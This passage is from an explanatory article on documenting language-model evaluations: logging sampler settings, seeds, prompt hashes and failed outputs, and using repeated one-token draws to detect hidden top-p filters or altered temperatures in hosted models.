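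If a service doesn't reveal a sampling setting, the report should say "not revealed" rather than leave the entry blank, so that readers know the evaluator checked. If the service returns a system fingerprint, the evaluator should save it with every answer, because a change between two answers may mean that the service changed during the test.

A report should briefly explain what the interval covers. The interval here is calculated by treating the 500 questions as a sample from a larger set and grouping the five answers to each question. Treating the 2,500 answers as answers to 2,500 separate questions would make it too narrow. NIST's guide AI 800-3 describes statistical models that can often measure this uncertainty more precisely than current methods, and demonstrates them on results from 22 language models.

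If another model grades the answers, the evaluator needs a second record for that model. Yang and colleagues used three models as graders, but their table of settings omits one of them, QwQ-32B, because they didn't test it. The International Network also recommends keeping the grader's logs.

### What to save for each request

A summary record can't show that every request followed the plan, so La Rosa saved a separate record for each generated answer, including the request's settings, raw output, parser result and token count. The records and code are public.

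Each request also listed the sampler's steps in order. In the versions of llama.cpp that La Rosa used, the server ran only the listed steps, so its default top-k, top-p and min-p filters stayed off when a test used plain temperature sampling.

La Rosa saved the prompt's hash, a short code that changes if any character of the text changes. The hashes matched when La Rosa reran three models in Transformers, so the prompt text can't explain any difference in scores. Hashes of the model files let others check that they have the same weights. Neither check covers anything the framework adds to the prompt afterward. One llama.cpp release inserted its own start-of-text token for Gemma 4, so La Rosa left that token out of the prompt.

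La Rosa calculated each seed from the model, quantization level, sampler, temperature, task, question and repetition number. Repeated answers therefore had different seeds, and anyone could work out which seed belonged to which answer. But the server handled up to eight requests at once, so La Rosa describes the runs as "seed-logged but not bit-exact". This is more accurate than "reproducible", which readers might take to mean identical text.

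The records also included failures that an ordinary script might have discarded. The server sometimes reported zero tokens for an answer that had run to the length limit. A later version of the server returned an error and no text. La Rosa counted both as capped outputs. In the tests that went up to T = 2.0, these made up 2,549 of 14,400 records, or almost 18%. If an evaluator dropped that many failed answers as technical errors, a true score of 40% would rise to 49%. Scores at high temperatures would rise most, because such failures were common there.

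Saving the raw text also made it possible to test the parser. Some models put their answers in bold, which the strict parsing rule didn't recognize. La Rosa regraded all 185,600 main-grid answers with a more tolerant rule, and only 598 grades changed. No model's loss of accuracy between temperatures 0.7 and 1.3 changed by more than one point.

### Checking for a hidden filter

An evaluator can test some of the recorded settings by sending the same prompt many times and requesting one token each time. In the five-token example at T = 1, token D has a probability of 3.17%, so it should appear about 317 times in 10,000 draws. The count will vary by chance, but it should usually fall between 283 and 351. If D never appears, the sampler is almost certainly not drawing from the full distribution at T = 1.

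A missing D doesn't prove that a filter removed it, because the service might also have lowered the temperature. The other counts tell these cases apart:

| What the sampler does | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, no filter | 6,364 | 2,341 | 861 | 317 | 117 |
| T = 1, top-p 0.95 | 6,652 | 2,447 | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| T = 0.3, no filter | 9,643 | 344 | 12 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| T = 1, A wrongly dropped | 0 | 6,439 | 2,369 | 871 | 321 |

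A filter doesn't change the relative probabilities of the tokens it keeps, so A still appears 2.7 times as often as B. At T = 0.3, which DeepSeek's API once used when a user requested 1.0, A appears 28 times as often.

The check can't identify which filter was applied. Top-p at 0.9 or 0.95 and min-p at 0.05 or 0.1 would all remove D and E and leave the same counts. Weaker filters are easy to miss. Top-p at 0.97 removes only E, so the evaluator has to look at every token. With a real vocabulary, it helps to add up the counts of all the unlikely tokens. If top-p at 0.999 removes tokens with a combined probability of 0.1%, those tokens would appear about ten times in 10,000 unfiltered draws, and the chance of seeing none is about one in 22,000.

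To find out whether the top-p filter is applied before or after temperature, the evaluator can repeat the test at T = 2 with top-p set to 0.9. D should appear about 1,020 times if temperature is applied first and never if the filter is applied first.

To calculate how often each token should appear, the evaluator needs the model's probabilities from before the sampler changed them, which vLLM returns by default. Probabilities from after the filter would give D an expected count of zero, so the test would seem to pass. If a company hosts an open model, the evaluator can get the expected probabilities by running the same weights elsewhere. The draws must also use different seeds, since a fixed seed could return the same token 10,000 times.

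A default filter is harder to detect in a closed model that doesn't return token probabilities. If the service accepts top-p, the evaluator can compare samples drawn at the default with samples drawn at an explicit top-p of 1. Tokens that appear only in the second group suggest that the default includes a filter. If the provider applies a filter whatever the user requests, both groups lack the same tokens and the comparison can't detect it.

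Even with full access, the check misses several kinds of fault. If a fault dropped token A on 1% of requests, A's expected count would fall by only 64, from 6,364 to 6,300, while the observed count typically varies by 48 by chance. A fault that depends on batch size might never occur during the test. One-token draws can't reveal a length limit, and they can reveal a repetition penalty only if some of the candidate tokens appear in the prompt. If the framework adds an unwanted token to the prompt, the reported probabilities and the draws change in the same way, so they still agree. To catch that error, the evaluator has to compare the exact prompt tokens or the model's probabilities with those from a second framework.
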